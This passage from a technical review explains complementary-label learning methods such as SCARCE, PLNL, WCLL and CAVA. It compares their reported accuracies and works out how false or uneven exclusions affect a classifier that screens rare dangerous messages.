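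Many methods for making exclusions with a model have this problem by design. Rules that exclude a class only when its probability is below 5%, or that exclude the lowest-ranked class, select the easy cases. To satisfy the assumption, the developer can ask yes/no questions about randomly chosen messages and classes, and require an answer even when the annotator is unsure. This produces more false exclusions, since the annotator can no longer skip the hard cases.

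### Several exclusions per input

SCARCE accepts any number of exclusions per input, including none. The unbiased estimate needs a change. Feng and colleagues derived a version for an input with s exclusions, assuming that every set of s wrong classes is equally likely:

(sum of losses on the candidates) − ((K − 1 − s) / s) × (sum of losses on the excluded classes)

With one exclusion, this equals the formula by Ishida and colleagues. With K − 1 exclusions, the second part disappears and leaves the ordinary loss on the remaining class. The negative weight that causes overfitting shrinks quickly as the number of exclusions grows. With ten classes, its magnitude is 8 for one exclusion, 1.25 for four and 0.125 for eight.

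Cross-entropy still caused severe overfitting in their tests, because the formula subtracts it and it has no upper limit. On CIFAR-10, with an average of about 4.5 exclusions per image, a standard network reached 18.0% accuracy with cross-entropy and 65.6% with a loss based on the absolute error in the probabilities, which cannot exceed 2.

A bounded loss can also be hard to train with, since it gives badly misclassified inputs no more weight than others. Feng and colleagues therefore replaced it with a logarithmic upper bound, which raised accuracy to 75.4%:

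−log(sum of the probabilities of the candidates)

For a single exclusion, this is the direct loss. For several, it differs from the sum of their direct losses. Suppose a classifier gives class A 20%, B 40% and C 40%, and an annotator excludes B and C. Treating the exclusions separately raises A's score by 0.27, while treating them as a set raises it by 0.80, as much as an ordinary label for A would.

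In practice, the difference was smaller. Forward correction on the split exclusions reached about 72% with the same network, compared with 75.4% for the logarithmic loss on whole sets. With another network, the best results were 75.2% and 75.8%.

### Adding pseudo-labels and more exclusions

All the methods so far leave the annotators' exclusions unchanged. Li, Li and Jia (2025), in *Complementary Label Learning with Positive Label Guessing and Negative Label Enhancement*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, add to them during training. Their method, PLNL, gives confident images an ordinary pseudo-label and gives the rest extra exclusions:

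1. Train a network with the direct loss for 20 passes through the data. Then make a lightly altered copy and a heavily altered copy of each image, and record the network's predictions for both over the last few passes.
2. Check each copy. It passes if its top class has stayed the same, has never been one of the image's exclusions, and has always had a probability above a threshold. Each image has its own threshold, based on the network's past confidence in it.
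3. If both copies pass, use the top class as the pseudo-label, which excludes every other class.
4. If one or neither passes, find the 100 to 500 images with the most similar predictions. Count how often each class appears among their exclusions, and add the most frequent ones to the image's own set.
5. Train on the enlarged sets and repeat the checks after each pass.

The fourth step relies on similar images usually having the same true class. Suppose there are ten classes, and an image has 250 neighbours from its own class, each labelled with one random class it doesn't belong to. Each wrong class is excluded about 28 times, and the true class is never excluded. If 25 of the neighbours belong to other classes, the true class is excluded about three times, still far less often than the wrong ones.

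The method adds exclusions cautiously. An image with ten possible classes and one exclusion gets one more exclusion if neither copy passed. If one copy passed, the number of exclusions it may gain grows from one towards two during training.

On CIFAR-10 with one random exclusion per image, PLNL reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for the direct loss. An earlier method, which combines the direct loss with a penalty for inconsistent predictions on altered copies of the same image, reached 94.2%. PLNL's lead over this method was much larger on STL-10, which has only 500 training images per class. There, PLNL reached 55.3% and the earlier method 35.0%.

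Removing the pseudo-labels lowered accuracy more than removing the extra exclusions. On STL-10, accuracy fell to 49.8% without pseudo-labels and to 53.2% without the extra exclusions. On CIFAR-100, where images started with about 50 exclusions on average, accuracy was 64.3% with the full method, 58.9% without pseudo-labels, and 63.1% without the extra exclusions.

Li and colleagues report that the enlarged sets on CIFAR-100 had a precision above 99% throughout training, but elsewhere they give a figure of 80.8%. They define the lower figure as the share of uncertain images whose true class is not among the exclusions, so the method ruled out the true class for about one uncertain image in five. The higher figure is probably the share of individual exclusions that were correct.

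The neighbours would be less reliable for a rare class. With only 100 dangerous messages in a million, at least 151 of the 250 nearest neighbours of a dangerous message must be benign, and "not chemical weapons" is a correct exclusion for all of those.

PLNL does not use a transition matrix, and it can fail when exclusions are uneven. When Li and colleagues spread exclusions unevenly over all nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell to 38.8%. Yu and colleagues had generated exclusions the same way, and forward correction with an estimated matrix reached 70.6% on them. On CIFAR-100 with uneven exclusions, PLNL did no better than chance.

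### Results on exclusions from people

Researchers have tested all these methods on the exclusions that crowd workers gave for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20 images in the CLImage project. These exclusions are uneven, depend on the picture and include mistakes, so they violate every assumption above to some degree. Random guessing is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-20.

| Method | Needed besides exclusions | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | Tested by |
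|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | – | 36.2% | 7.9% | Ye and colleagues |
| Unbiased estimate with gradient ascent | – | 37.3% | 7.1% | Ye and colleagues |
| Forward correction | Transition matrix | 39.3% | 19.8% | Ye and colleagues |
| SCARCE | Base rates | 42.0% | 20.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| PLNL | – | 64.4% | 9.9% | Li and colleagues |

The three studies used different networks and training settings, so small differences between their results mean little. Ye and colleagues also made the task easier for their methods by using labels that a developer with only exclusions would not have. They calculated the matrix for forward correction from the true labels of the training images, and they chose the best version of each classifier using ordinary labels for a tenth of the training data.

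PLNL was far ahead with ten classes but reached only about half the accuracy of SCARCE and forward correction with twenty. One likely reason is that SCARCE and forward correction allow annotators to exclude some classes more often than others, while the other three methods assume exclusions are spread evenly. Uneven exclusions probably do more harm when there are more classes, because each wrong class then has fewer exclusions to rule it out.

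## What changes in training when the dangerous class is rare

Nearly all the tests of these losses used equally common classes. In the running example, only 100 of a million messages are dangerous, so their loss is a tiny part of the total that training reduces. A method such as SCARCE also has to estimate that part indirectly, by subtracting one large quantity from another, and an error that is small relative to either quantity can be larger than the difference between them.

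### A small difference between two large terms

Suppose annotators correctly mark a random half of the benign messages "not chemical weapons". If U and N again stand for averages over the unmarked and marked messages, and ℓ(f) for the loss for treating a message as dangerous, SCARCE estimates the dangerous messages' part of the loss as:

0.50005 × U[ℓ(f)] − 0.49995 × N[ℓ(f)]

The unmarked messages consist of 499,950 benign ones and the 100 dangerous ones. The subtraction should cancel the benign ones, so if the average loss on a dangerous message is 1, the correct result is 0.0001.

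Chance differences between the two groups of benign messages can easily exceed that. Let c be the share of benign messages that annotators mark, and n the total number of messages. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the unmarked messages contribute about (1 − c)/n to the variance of the result, and the marked ones about (1 − c)²/(cn). Adding these and taking the square root gives:

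standard error ≈ √((1 − c) / (cn))

This estimate follows from the SCARCE formula but is not in the paper by Wang and colleagues. Nobody has tested it on real traffic. The table applies it to the running example.

| Benign messages marked | Benign messages left unmarked, per million | Standard error with a million messages | Messages needed for a standard error of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 499,950 | 0.0010 | 100 million |
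| 90% | 99,990 | 0.00033 | 11 million |
| 99% | 9,999 | 0.00010 | 1 million |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.00003 | 100,000 |

With half the benign messages marked, a developer needs about 100 million messages to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Reducing it to a tenth of the signal would take 100 times as many. The same noise hardly matters for plumbing, because plumbing messages contribute about 0.11 to the loss, compared with 0.0001 for dangerous messages.

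Near-complete exclusion matters far more when the dangerous class is rare than when it is common. Excluding 99.9% of the harmless messages instead of 50% doubles the number of exclusions but cuts the number of messages needed a thousandfold. It also leaves only 1,100 unmarked messages in a million, including all 100 dangerous ones. At thirty seconds each, a reviewer could read them all in about nine hours and would no longer need the subtraction.

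For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the classifier is fixed, the base rate is known and every exclusion is correct. A classifier that gives nearly the same score to all benign messages would have less noise. If the standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 1, the numbers in the last column would be 100 times smaller.

The formula also assumes that annotators leave messages unmarked at random, but the 0.1% they leave unmarked would probably be the hardest cases. If all 1,000 unmarked benign messages were chemistry homework, the formula would in effect add about 890 homework messages to the 100 dangerous ones.

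Finally, the calculation assumes that annotators can rule danger out but never confirm it. If they could recognise dangerous messages, checking a random half of the traffic would produce 50 positive examples. Multiplying the average loss on these by the base rate would estimate the same quantity with a standard error of about 0.000014, one-seventieth of the error from the subtraction. By this measure, one confirmed dangerous message, chosen at random, would give as precise an estimate as 100 million half-marked messages, though it could not represent every kind of danger.

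### Noise in each training step

A network normally learns from small batches, where the noise is much greater. Wang and colleagues used batches of 256 images. In the running example, 97% of such batches would contain no dangerous message. With half the benign messages marked, the standard error for a batch would be about 0.06, or 625 times the signal.

The estimate would then fall below zero in about half the batches. SCARCE replaces a negative estimate with its absolute value, which works well when overfitting causes the negative values, but here they would mostly be noise. The average absolute value of that noise is about 0.05, so training would reduce the loss mainly by reducing the noise. The network could do this by giving every message almost the same score. The other part of the formula rewards low danger scores on known negatives, so the likely result is a classifier that labels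 every message benign.

More data eventually solves this problem, but a class that contributes less to the loss needs more of it. Wang and colleagues' bound on this bias contains a factor that shrinks towards zero as the data grows. With half the benign messages marked and losses of at most 1, that factor is still about 0.98 for the dangerous class at a million messages, and it falls to 0.14 at 100 million.

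### Estimating an unknown base rate

A developer who does not know the base rate that SCARCE needs can try to estimate it from known negatives and unlabelled messages. Suppose no dangerous message resembles a recipe, and cookery makes up 11.1111% of benign messages. Its share of all messages is slightly lower, at 11.1100%, because that total also includes the dangerous ones. Dividing 11.1100 by 11.1111 gives 0.9999, the benign share of traffic, so the base rate of dangerous messages is 0.0001.

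Wang and colleagues automate this comparison with an existing method called Best Bin Estimation:

1. Train a network to distinguish known negatives from unlabelled inputs, holding some of each back.
2. For each possible score threshold, find the share of held-back unlabelled inputs that look at least that much like known negatives. Divide it by the same share for the held-back known negatives.
3. Choose the threshold with the lowest ratio, after an allowance for sampling error. This ratio is the estimated share of non-members, and the remainder is the base rate.
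4. Repeat for every class and rescale the base rates so that they add up to 1.

The lowest ratio is the right one because members of the class can only increase the number of unlabelled inputs above a threshold. Apart from sampling error, every ratio is therefore at least as large as the true share of non-members. A ratio equals that share when no members score above its threshold.

The method needs an assumption called irreducibility. Without it, the data do not determine the base rate, as *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) explains. The million messages could include 100 dangerous ones, or 200, half of which look exactly like a random sample of benign traffic. Both descriptions fit the same data, and *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows algebraically that infinitely many others do too.

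Irreducibility rules out these alternatives by requiring that the distribution of dangerous messages is not a mixture containing the whole benign distribution. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) gives an intuitive version of this condition. Applied here, it means that there must be some kind of benign message, probably such as pancake recipes, that never appears among the dangerous ones. Some dangerous messages can still look like chemistry homework, as long as other benign topics contain no dangerous messages.

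The assumption fails if every kind of message has some minimum chance of being dangerous, a case that *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) describes. For example, people might hide dangerous requests in coded language on any topic. If that minimum were 1 in 20,000, even for recipes, the method would estimate a base rate of about 0.00005, half the true value. The same minimum would hardly affect the estimate for a class with a base rate of 10%.

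Even when irreducibility holds, an estimate of a class's base rate can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case. Wang and colleagues tested their estimator on four balanced image collections, where every class had a base rate of 0.1 and half of all images had an exclusion for any given class. They repeated the test five times and considered the estimates generally accurate. The standard deviations ranged from about 0.004 to 0.047, and the average estimate for one CIFAR-10 class was 0.073. An error of 0.004 is only 4% of a base rate of 0.1, but it is 40 times the base rate of the dangerous class.

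More data would reduce the error, but the cookery comparison would be too imprecise even with a million known benign messages and a separate million unlabelled ones. Chance variation in the number of recipes would give the estimated base rate a standard error of about 0.004. Using all eight benign topics other than chemistry homework would reduce the standard error to 0.0005, which is still five times the true base rate.

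The known negatives must also be an almost perfectly random sample of benign messages. If annotators were 0.1% more likely to mark a recipe than another benign message, the cookery comparison would give a base rate of about 0.001, ten times the true value.

If a developer used a base rate 0.004 too high, SCARCE would subtract too little, in effect adding 4,000 benign messages to the 100 dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues' robustness test does not cover such an error. They multiplied each base rate by a random factor centred on 1, which changes a small base rate by a small amount, but estimation errors don't necessarily shrink with the base rate.

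*Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (Pham, Herrmann and Zabih, 2025) describes one option for a developer who has some ordinary labels. The method estimates each class's share by combining a classifier's predictions with labelled examples, giving more weight to labels from classes that are seldom labelled. The estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the labelling rates are correct. In most of the settings tested in the paper, an earlier method greatly overestimated the shares of the common classes. The newer method could correct such errors, but it would need labelled dangerous messages.

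### Weighted Complementary-Label Learning

Another approach is to change how much each class counts in the loss. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Imbalanced Complementary-Label Learning via Weighted Loss*, developed a method called WCLL for classes of unequal size. (They are a different group from the one that excluded classes one at a time in few-shot learning.) WCLL adds a weight ω for each class to the unbiased estimate of Ishida and colleagues. The loss for "not class j" becomes:

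(ω_1 ℓ_1 + ω_2 ℓ_2 + … + ω_K ℓ_K) − (K − 1) ω_j ℓ_j

Each class's weight is inversely proportional to its share of the exclusions. Wei and colleagues assume that this share is inversely proportional to the size of the class, so that annotators exclude rare classes most often. The weights are therefore proportional to class size, whereas the usual remedy with ordinary labels gives rare classes more weight.

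Under this assumption, 99.2% of all exclusions in the running example would be "not chemical weapons", and a small weight would keep these labels from dominating training. But if annotators chose evenly among the wrong classes, only 11.1% of exclusions would be "not chemical weapons", compared with 9.9% for "not plumbing". Weights based on class size would then reduce the dangerous class's already tiny contribution by a further factor of 1,111 relative to plumbing's. Wei and colleagues found that accuracy on handwritten digits fell when they used random weights or changed the assumed shares.

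In these experiments, some classes were rarer than others by a fixed ratio. The table compares WCLL with the best of the other methods tested. Where the table gives a range, it covers the results for different choices of which classes to make rare.

| Training images | Rare classes | Size of common classes relative to rare ones | WCLL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 1 | 2.5 | 71.4–73.0% | 66.9–71.3% |
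| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 5 | 5 | 53.6–55.2% | 36.2–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 classes | 2 | 5 | 51.0–54.8% | 47.1–53.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 classes | 4 | 10 | 40.4% | 40.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 5 classes | 1 | 10 | 52.6–57.3% | 51.5–60.2% |

WCLL's gains were large when half the digits were rare and mostly small in other tests. With a single rare class, it sometimes did worse than other methods. In one such test on CIFAR-10, it reached 58.9%, compared with 62.9% for a method by Feng and colleagues. Wei and colleagues suspect that the negative term in the loss caused overfitting.

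With a ratio of 2, balancing the digits by discarding images from common classes reached 49.6%, and balancing them by adding images to rare classes reached 46.1%, compared with 72.3% for WCLL.

The test closest to screening used mammograms, of which about 61% were normal, 19% showed a harmless abnormality and 20% showed cancer. WCLL reached 57.6% accuracy, 12.6 percentage points above the next best method. But nearly all of its advantage on the two smaller classes came from harmless abnormalities, which it recognised 76.5% of the time. It recognised only 34.2% of cancers, compared with 33.5% for the best other method and 33.3% for random guessing among the three classes.

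None of these classes was as rare as the dangerous class is in screening. With five classes and a ratio of 10, a single rare class makes up 2.4% of the training images, which is 240 times the dangerous class's share of messages.

Wei and colleagues also evaluated the classifiers on balanced test sets, which make false alarms look much less serious than they would be in use. Suppose a new training method raises recall on dangerous messages from 50% to 90% but also raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. On a balanced test with ten classes, accuracy could rise by about three percentage points. In a million real messages containing 100 dangerous ones, the classifier would catch 40 more of the dangerous messages and wrongly flag about 9,000 more benign ones.

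### Uneven exclusions and uneven classes

WCLL is designed for data in which rare classes and frequent exclusions go together, but later experiments varied them separately. Uneven exclusions can be harmless when the classes are balanced. In the BICL labels that Mai and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, the most frequently excluded class was excluded almost 5,000 times as often as the least. Accuracy did not suffer for the classes with few exclusions, and was often higher than with evenly spread exclusions, because forward correction can use the uneven pattern.

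The opposite case is much more harmful. Mai and Lin (2025), in *Intra-Cluster Mixup*, made the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest and spread the exclusions evenly over the wrong classes. The most common exclusion was only about 1.4 times as common as the least common, so the labels looked almost balanced. Yet accuracy with the direct loss fell from 65.5% to 22.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.8% to 50.2% on handwritten digits. Forward correction did about as badly. A developer therefore cannot infer from balanced exclusions that the classes are balanced.

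Mai and Lin tried to help small classes by sharing exclusions between similar images. They started from Mixup, which blends two images and gives the result the labels of both. Blending a cat labelled "not truck" with a truck labelled "not dog" creates a false exclusion, since the result is partly a truck. On CIFAR-10, ordinary Mixup had a false-exclusion rate of 15.8%. Their version groups similar images into 50 clusters and blends only images from the same cluster, which reduced the rate to 3.2%.

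With the direct loss and a class ratio of 100, this raised accuracy from 22.4% to 36.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.2% to 85.8% on digits. On the crowd workers' exclusions for CIFAR-10, with a ratio of 10, accuracy rose from 17.8% to 28.4%. Another variant blends three images and gives more weight to the exclusions of the images closest to the blend. It further improved results for small classes on CIFAR-10 but did worse on digits.

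At a ratio of 100, the smallest of ten classes makes up about 0.4% of the training images, which is 40 times the base rate in the running example. Blending could hurt performance on a much rarer class. Even if all 100 dangerous messages were in one average-sized cluster of 20,000, more than 99% of their blending partners would be benign. If each message had one exclusion, chosen uniformly at random, about one partner in nine would pass the label "not chemical weapons" to the dangerous message it was blended with.

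## When exclusions are wrong, and how errors are found

A false exclusion trains a classifier to suppress the true class, and it can take dozens of correct exclusions to reverse this. Most causes of false exclusions affect rare or poorly learned classes more than others, so the average error rate can be low even when one class fails completely. Developers can find many of the errors with a small set of correctly labelled examples, but that set has to include the dangerous class.

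### How much harm one false exclusion does

One false exclusion can outweigh many correct ones because it rules out the only right class rather than one of many wrong ones. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives the true class a probability of 90% and each of the others about 1.1%. With the direct loss, a false exclusion lowers the true class's score by 0.9 times the size of the training step. A correct exclusion raises it by only about 0.01 times the step, because the classifier already gave the excluded class a low probability. It therefore takes 89 correct exclusions to make up for one false one.

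If one exclusion in 90 is false, the classifier's confidence in the true class therefore stops rising at 90%. In general, if a share η of exclusions is false and the rest fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong classes, the average loss is lowest when the true class has a probability of:

1 − (K − 1)η

If the formula gives a negative number, the best probability is zero. In *CAVA*, Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026) measured the damage by training classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the direct loss and one artificial exclusion per picture. The table compares their results with the formula, which follows from the loss but is not in their paper.

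| False exclusions | Best probability for the true class, by calculation | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 68.5% |
| 5% | 55% | 38.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 7.9% |
| 25% | 0% | 1.2% |

With most of the false exclusions removed, accuracy was 79–82% at all four error rates. Without this step, exclusions with a 10% error rate are no better than blind guesses, so the classifier learns nothing from them. At 25%, a picture of a cat gets the label "not cat" more often than any other label, and the classifier learns to avoid the right answer. At 5%, the true class should still rank well above the others, yet accuracy fell by more than half. The network probably memorised individual false exclusions, since it saw each one 200 times.

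Very few mistakes could remove the evidence for a rare class. Suppose each of the million messages in the running example gets one exclusion. If ten of the 100 dangerous messages get the wrong label "not chemical weapons" and the other 90 get exclusions spread evenly over the benign classes, the labels on dangerous messages look like blind guesses. They provide no evidence for the dangerous class, even though 99.999% of all exclusions are correct.

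### Classes that a model has hardly learned

A model that has hardly learned a class can wrongly exclude it almost every time it is the correct answer. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (Cho, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard this can be to see in an average. The aim was to choose the most useful part of a large image collection for training, which first required a pseudo-label for every image. An earlier method, ELFS, gets these labels by clustering features from a network trained on other images. Cho and colleagues instead used FixMatch, with ordinary labels for 10% of the images. The table shows the share of correct pseudo-labels.

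| Collection | Method | All classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes (Food-101) | Clustering | 42.81% | 0.40% |
| Dishes (Food-101) | FixMatch | 61.66% | 20.13% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | Clustering | 38.1% | 0.00% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | FixMatch | 49.2% | 5.28% |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | Clustering | 24.3% | 0.00% |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | FixMatch | 52.6% | 8.00% |

Food-101 has 750 training images of each dish, so clustering correctly labeled about three images of the dish it did worst on. That dish was as common as the others, but its images were hard to tell from theirs using features from a network trained on other kinds of pictures.

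These are first guesses, but they show what the same model's exclusions would look like. If a developer excluded one random class other than the model's guess, the formula from Xu and colleagues gives an average false exclusion rate of 0.57%. For the worst dish, the rate would be 0.996%, slightly higher than the 0.990% for blind guessing. If the developer excluded every class except the guess, 99.6% of the worst dish's images would have their true class excluded.

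In the final test on food, Cho and colleagues used each set of pseudo-labels to choose half of the images, gave the chosen images their correct labels and trained a new classifier on them. The two classifiers reached 73.3% and 73.9% accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that result would also have missed how much the two sets of pseudo-labels differed on the worst dish. On the object photographs, where some classes are much larger than others, the accuracies were further apart, at 68.1% and 70.6%. The classifier that relied on clustering recognised no test images from its worst class.

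### Mistakes that training repeats

A model that trains on its own predictions can remain poor at recognising the classes it was poor at initially. *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (Guo, Huang and Li, 2026) describes how this happens in image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. Noise in sonar scans or underwater photographs lowers the model's confidence in every class, and its confidence in rare classes is already lower because it has seen fewer examples of them. A single high confidence threshold then discards most pseudo-labels (predictions reused as training labels) for rare classes. The model gets few further examples of those classes from the unlabelled images, so its confidence in them falls again.

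Guo and colleagues separated the two causes by testing balanced and unbalanced sets of images, each with and without added noise. With both noise and imbalance, the share of rare-class predictions that the threshold discarded rose by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points more than the sum of the two separate effects. Exclusions could make this cycle worse, because an ordinary pseudo-label threshold only ignores a class with low probability, while an exclusion rule trains the model against it.

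Some methods also cannot correct an early mistake. In the facial-expression system from Cai and colleagues, an excluded expression plays no part in later rounds of prediction. Removing it also raises the probabilities of the remaining expressions, so a wrong answer can look more certain in the next round. If a text classifier worked this way and wrongly excluded the dangerous class from 5% of the remaining dangerous messages in each round, it would miss about 40% of all dangerous messages after ten rounds. UPS starts afresh in each round, so it can reverse a false exclusion if the new network has learned the class better.

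The bias can start in the labelled data. Pham and colleagues point out that pseudo-labels tend to reproduce the class proportions of the labelled examples, even when the proportions in the unlabelled data are different. In the running example, even a random sample of ten thousand messages may contain no dangerous ones. A model trained on such a sample would not learn to assign messages to the dangerous class, and self-training would not correct this.

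### Inputs that fit several classes, or none

Harmful messages often belong to more than one category, so a label for one category can be wrongly treated as ruling out the others. For example, a message from someone who wants to hurt a neighbour without getting caught involves violence, physical harm and deception. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked ten experts to label 15,063 prompts and AI responses with every category that applied from a list of 15. After a majority vote, the items had 24,034 labels, or about 1.6 each.

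To save money, Kou and colleagues recorded only the most obvious category for each item in their training data. If a developer did the same for the 15,063 items and treated the other 14 categories as exclusions, the calculated number of false exclusions would be about 9,000 out of 211,000, or about 4%. That is similar to the rate for crowd workers on CIFAR-10, but the labelling rule would cause these errors even if the experts made no mistakes.

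The missing category can also be the most serious one. In an example from Kou and colleagues, a request about using minors in a financial scheme is labeled "illegal activity" but not "child exploitation". They therefore treat unmarked categories as unknown and estimate them from the labels of similar messages. Developers should likewise record an exclusion only when an annotator has considered that class.

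Every exclusion is true for content that fits none of the known classes, but training on these exclusions can still make a screening model miss dangerous content. If someone asks about a radiological weapon, "not chemical weapons" is correct, but training on it lowers the only score that could have flagged the request. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes a method that looks for images from outside the class list and trains on exclusions for them instead of assigning them to a class. A method of this kind could also mistake a dangerous message for unlisted content, since both are unusual. If it then excluded one of the ten classes at random, it would have a one in ten chance of excluding the correct class.

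People can word a dangerous request so that it appears to be about a harmless subject, which can lead both human annotators and models to exclude the true class.

### Finding false exclusions with CAVA

Developers can look for false exclusions by comparing them with a small set of examples whose true classes they have checked. Data valuation methods already do this for ordinary labels. They score each training example by how much it is likely to help or harm training, and the developer discards the worst. One such method, LAVA, uses optimal transport, which matches training examples to checked ones so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. This difference depends on both the pictures and their labels. To compare two labels, LAVA compares all the training pictures that have one with all the checked pictures that have the other.

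That comparison breaks down for exclusions, because the label "cat" means "cat" in the checked set but "not cat" in the training set. Mai and colleagues show that the result then depends on the error rate. Suppose there are ten equally common classes:

- If 25% of exclusions are false, cats make up 25% of the pictures labelled "not cat", compared with 10% of all pictures. The group looks somewhat like cats, so a cat labelled "not cat" matches the checked cats unusually well. This identifies it as a false exclusion.
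- If 10% are false, the group has the same mix of classes as the whole collection, and the label has no effect on the ranking.
- If 4% are false, cats make up only 4% of the group. The group looks less like cats than average, and the ranking reverses. A developer who trusted it would discard correct exclusions and keep false ones.

For K classes and an error rate of η, the strength of the signal is (Kη − 1)/(K − 1). This is negative when η is below 1/K, the error rate of random guessing. Any useful annotator makes fewer errors than that, so ordinary data valuation tends to fail on the exclusions a developer would want to use.

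CAVA, the method that Mai and colleagues propose instead, has four steps:

1. Use a fixed network to turn every picture into a list of numbers, for both the training pictures and the checked ones.
2. For each training picture, give more weight to the checked pictures that resemble it most. Add up the weights for each class to get a probability for that class.
3. Compare the excluded class with the most probable of the other classes. The label margin is negative if the excluded class is more probable and positive if it is less probable.
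4. Flag the exclusion if its margin is zero or negative. Then either delete it or turn it into an ordinary label, since a false exclusion names the true class.

A cat labelled "not cat" gets a negative margin if it looks most like the checked cats. This comparison doesn't use the error rate, so the margin's sign means the same thing at every rate.

Some tests used features from CLIP, which had not trained on any labels from these collections. In these tests on CIFAR-10, CAVA scored a random correct exclusion higher than a random false one more than 99% of the time at every error rate from 2% to 25%. The method adapted from LAVA did so 34% of the time at an error rate of 2%, 50% at 10% and 77% at 25%. Whether the adapted method reversed the ranking also depended on the features. On exclusions from crowd workers, it got 76% of these comparisons right with CLIP but only 8% with a network that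 had trained on the true labels. The proof covers only evenly spread exclusions, and people's exclusions are uneven.

The table shows CAVA's results on the crowd workers' exclusions, with CLIP features, 2,000 checked pictures and the direct loss.

| Result | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged exclusions that were false | 87.1% | 75.4% |
| Share of false exclusions that CAVA flagged | 86.4% | 59.6% |
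| Accuracy with all exclusions | 42.4% | 7.7% |
| Accuracy after deleting flagged exclusions | 77.9% | 8.5% |
| Accuracy after turning them into ordinary labels | 81.8% | 41.7% |

With ten classes, deleting fewer than 4% of the labels nearly doubled accuracy. With twenty, deletion hardly helped, probably because the direct loss also performs poorly when exclusions are uneven. Nearly all of the gain with twenty classes came from the new ordinary labels, which name a picture's class. By calculation, only about 920 of the 50,000 pictures received one, and about 690 of these labels were correct.

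The paper's headline accuracies, 85.7% on CIFAR-10 and 48.9% on CIFAR-20, rely on features from networks trained on the true label of every picture. A developer with only exclusions would not have those features. With a network trained only on the 2,000 checked pictures, 53% of flags on CIFAR-10 and 29% on CIFAR-20 were right, and the final accuracies were 72.5% and 34.1%.

The checked pictures could also serve as ordinary training data. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 25% false exclusions, a classifier trained only on 2,000 checked pictures reached 71.5%. CAVA reached 75.2% when its features came from the same 2,000 pictures and 87.9% when they came from CLIP, so much of its advantage in this test came from CLIP.

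Mai and colleagues found that optimal transport does not help CAVA detect errors. Without it, CAVA flags an exclusion whenever the excluded class is the first guess of a simple classifier built from the checked pictures. This version did about as well as the full one in most tests. It did better when they cut five of the ten classes in the checked set to a fifth of their size, because transport forces the training pictures to match the class proportions of the checked ones. The simpler version is the better choice for a developer in the running example, since a checked set with enough dangerous examples would have very different proportions from real traffic.

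### What a flag means for a rare class

Mai and colleagues give a formula for the share of flagged exclusions that are really false. If η is the share of all exclusions that are false and e is the error rate of the classifier that checks them, this precision is:

η(1 − e) / (η(1 − e) + (1 − η)e / (K − 1))

For example, suppose that 1% of 10,000 exclusions are false, there are ten classes, and a checker predicts the wrong class 10% of the time. The checker predicts the true class for 90 of the 100 false exclusions and flags them. It also predicts the wrong class for 990 of the 9,900 correct exclusions. One in nine of these wrong predictions is the excluded class, which adds 110 mistaken flags. Only 90 of the 200 flags are right, a precision of 45%.

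Deleting the flagged exclusions is still worthwhile at 45% precision, because it removes nine in ten of the false exclusions and only about 1% of the correct ones. Turning the flagged exclusions into ordinary labels would be a mistake, because more than half of the new labels would be wrong. If 25% of exclusions were false, the same checker's precision would be 96%.

The formula assumes that all classes are equally common, that annotators' errors are random and that the checker's wrong guesses do not depend on which class the annotator excluded. It was accurate to within 1.5 percentage points on artificial exclusions, but it underestimated precision by 15 to 57 points on the crowd workers' exclusions. Mai and colleagues attribute this to people's correct exclusions being uneven and their errors concentrating on ambiguous pictures. An underestimate is safer than an overestimate because it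 discourages developers from creating wrong labels.

A rare class can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose an annotator in the running example correctly labels all 999,900 benign messages "not chemical weapons" but also labels 50 of the 100 dangerous ones this way. The same checker would flag 45 of the 50 false exclusions. If its wrong guesses on benign messages fell evenly on the other nine classes, it would also flag about 11,110 correct exclusions, so only 0.4% of its flags would be right. A developer who expected 45% and turned the flagged exclusions into ordinary labels would train the classifier on about 11,110 harmless messages labelled "chemical weapons".

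The flags could still help a human reviewer. At thirty seconds per message, reading all 11,155 flagged messages would take 93 hours and turn up 45 dangerous ones, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size.

All this depends on the checker recognising 90% of dangerous messages, which cannot be judged from its overall error rate. A checker that recognised none would flag no false exclusions, just as clustering recognised almost no images of the worst dish. The checked set therefore needs dangerous examples. On CIFAR-10 with CLIP features, five checked pictures per class gave 82.9% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for 200 per class. Five dangerous messages might be enough if they all resembled one another, but they could hardly represent every way of asking for dangerous help.

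### Separate thresholds for each class

Developers can also prevent some false exclusions by changing the rule that creates them. Guo and colleagues replaced the single threshold in their segmentation system with one for each class. They lowered it for classes that the model found difficult, and also corrected for classes that it predicted too often or too rarely. Recall on rare classes rose from 62.5% to 86.4%, and precision rose from 77.6% to 84.0%, so the extra predictions did not add false alarms.

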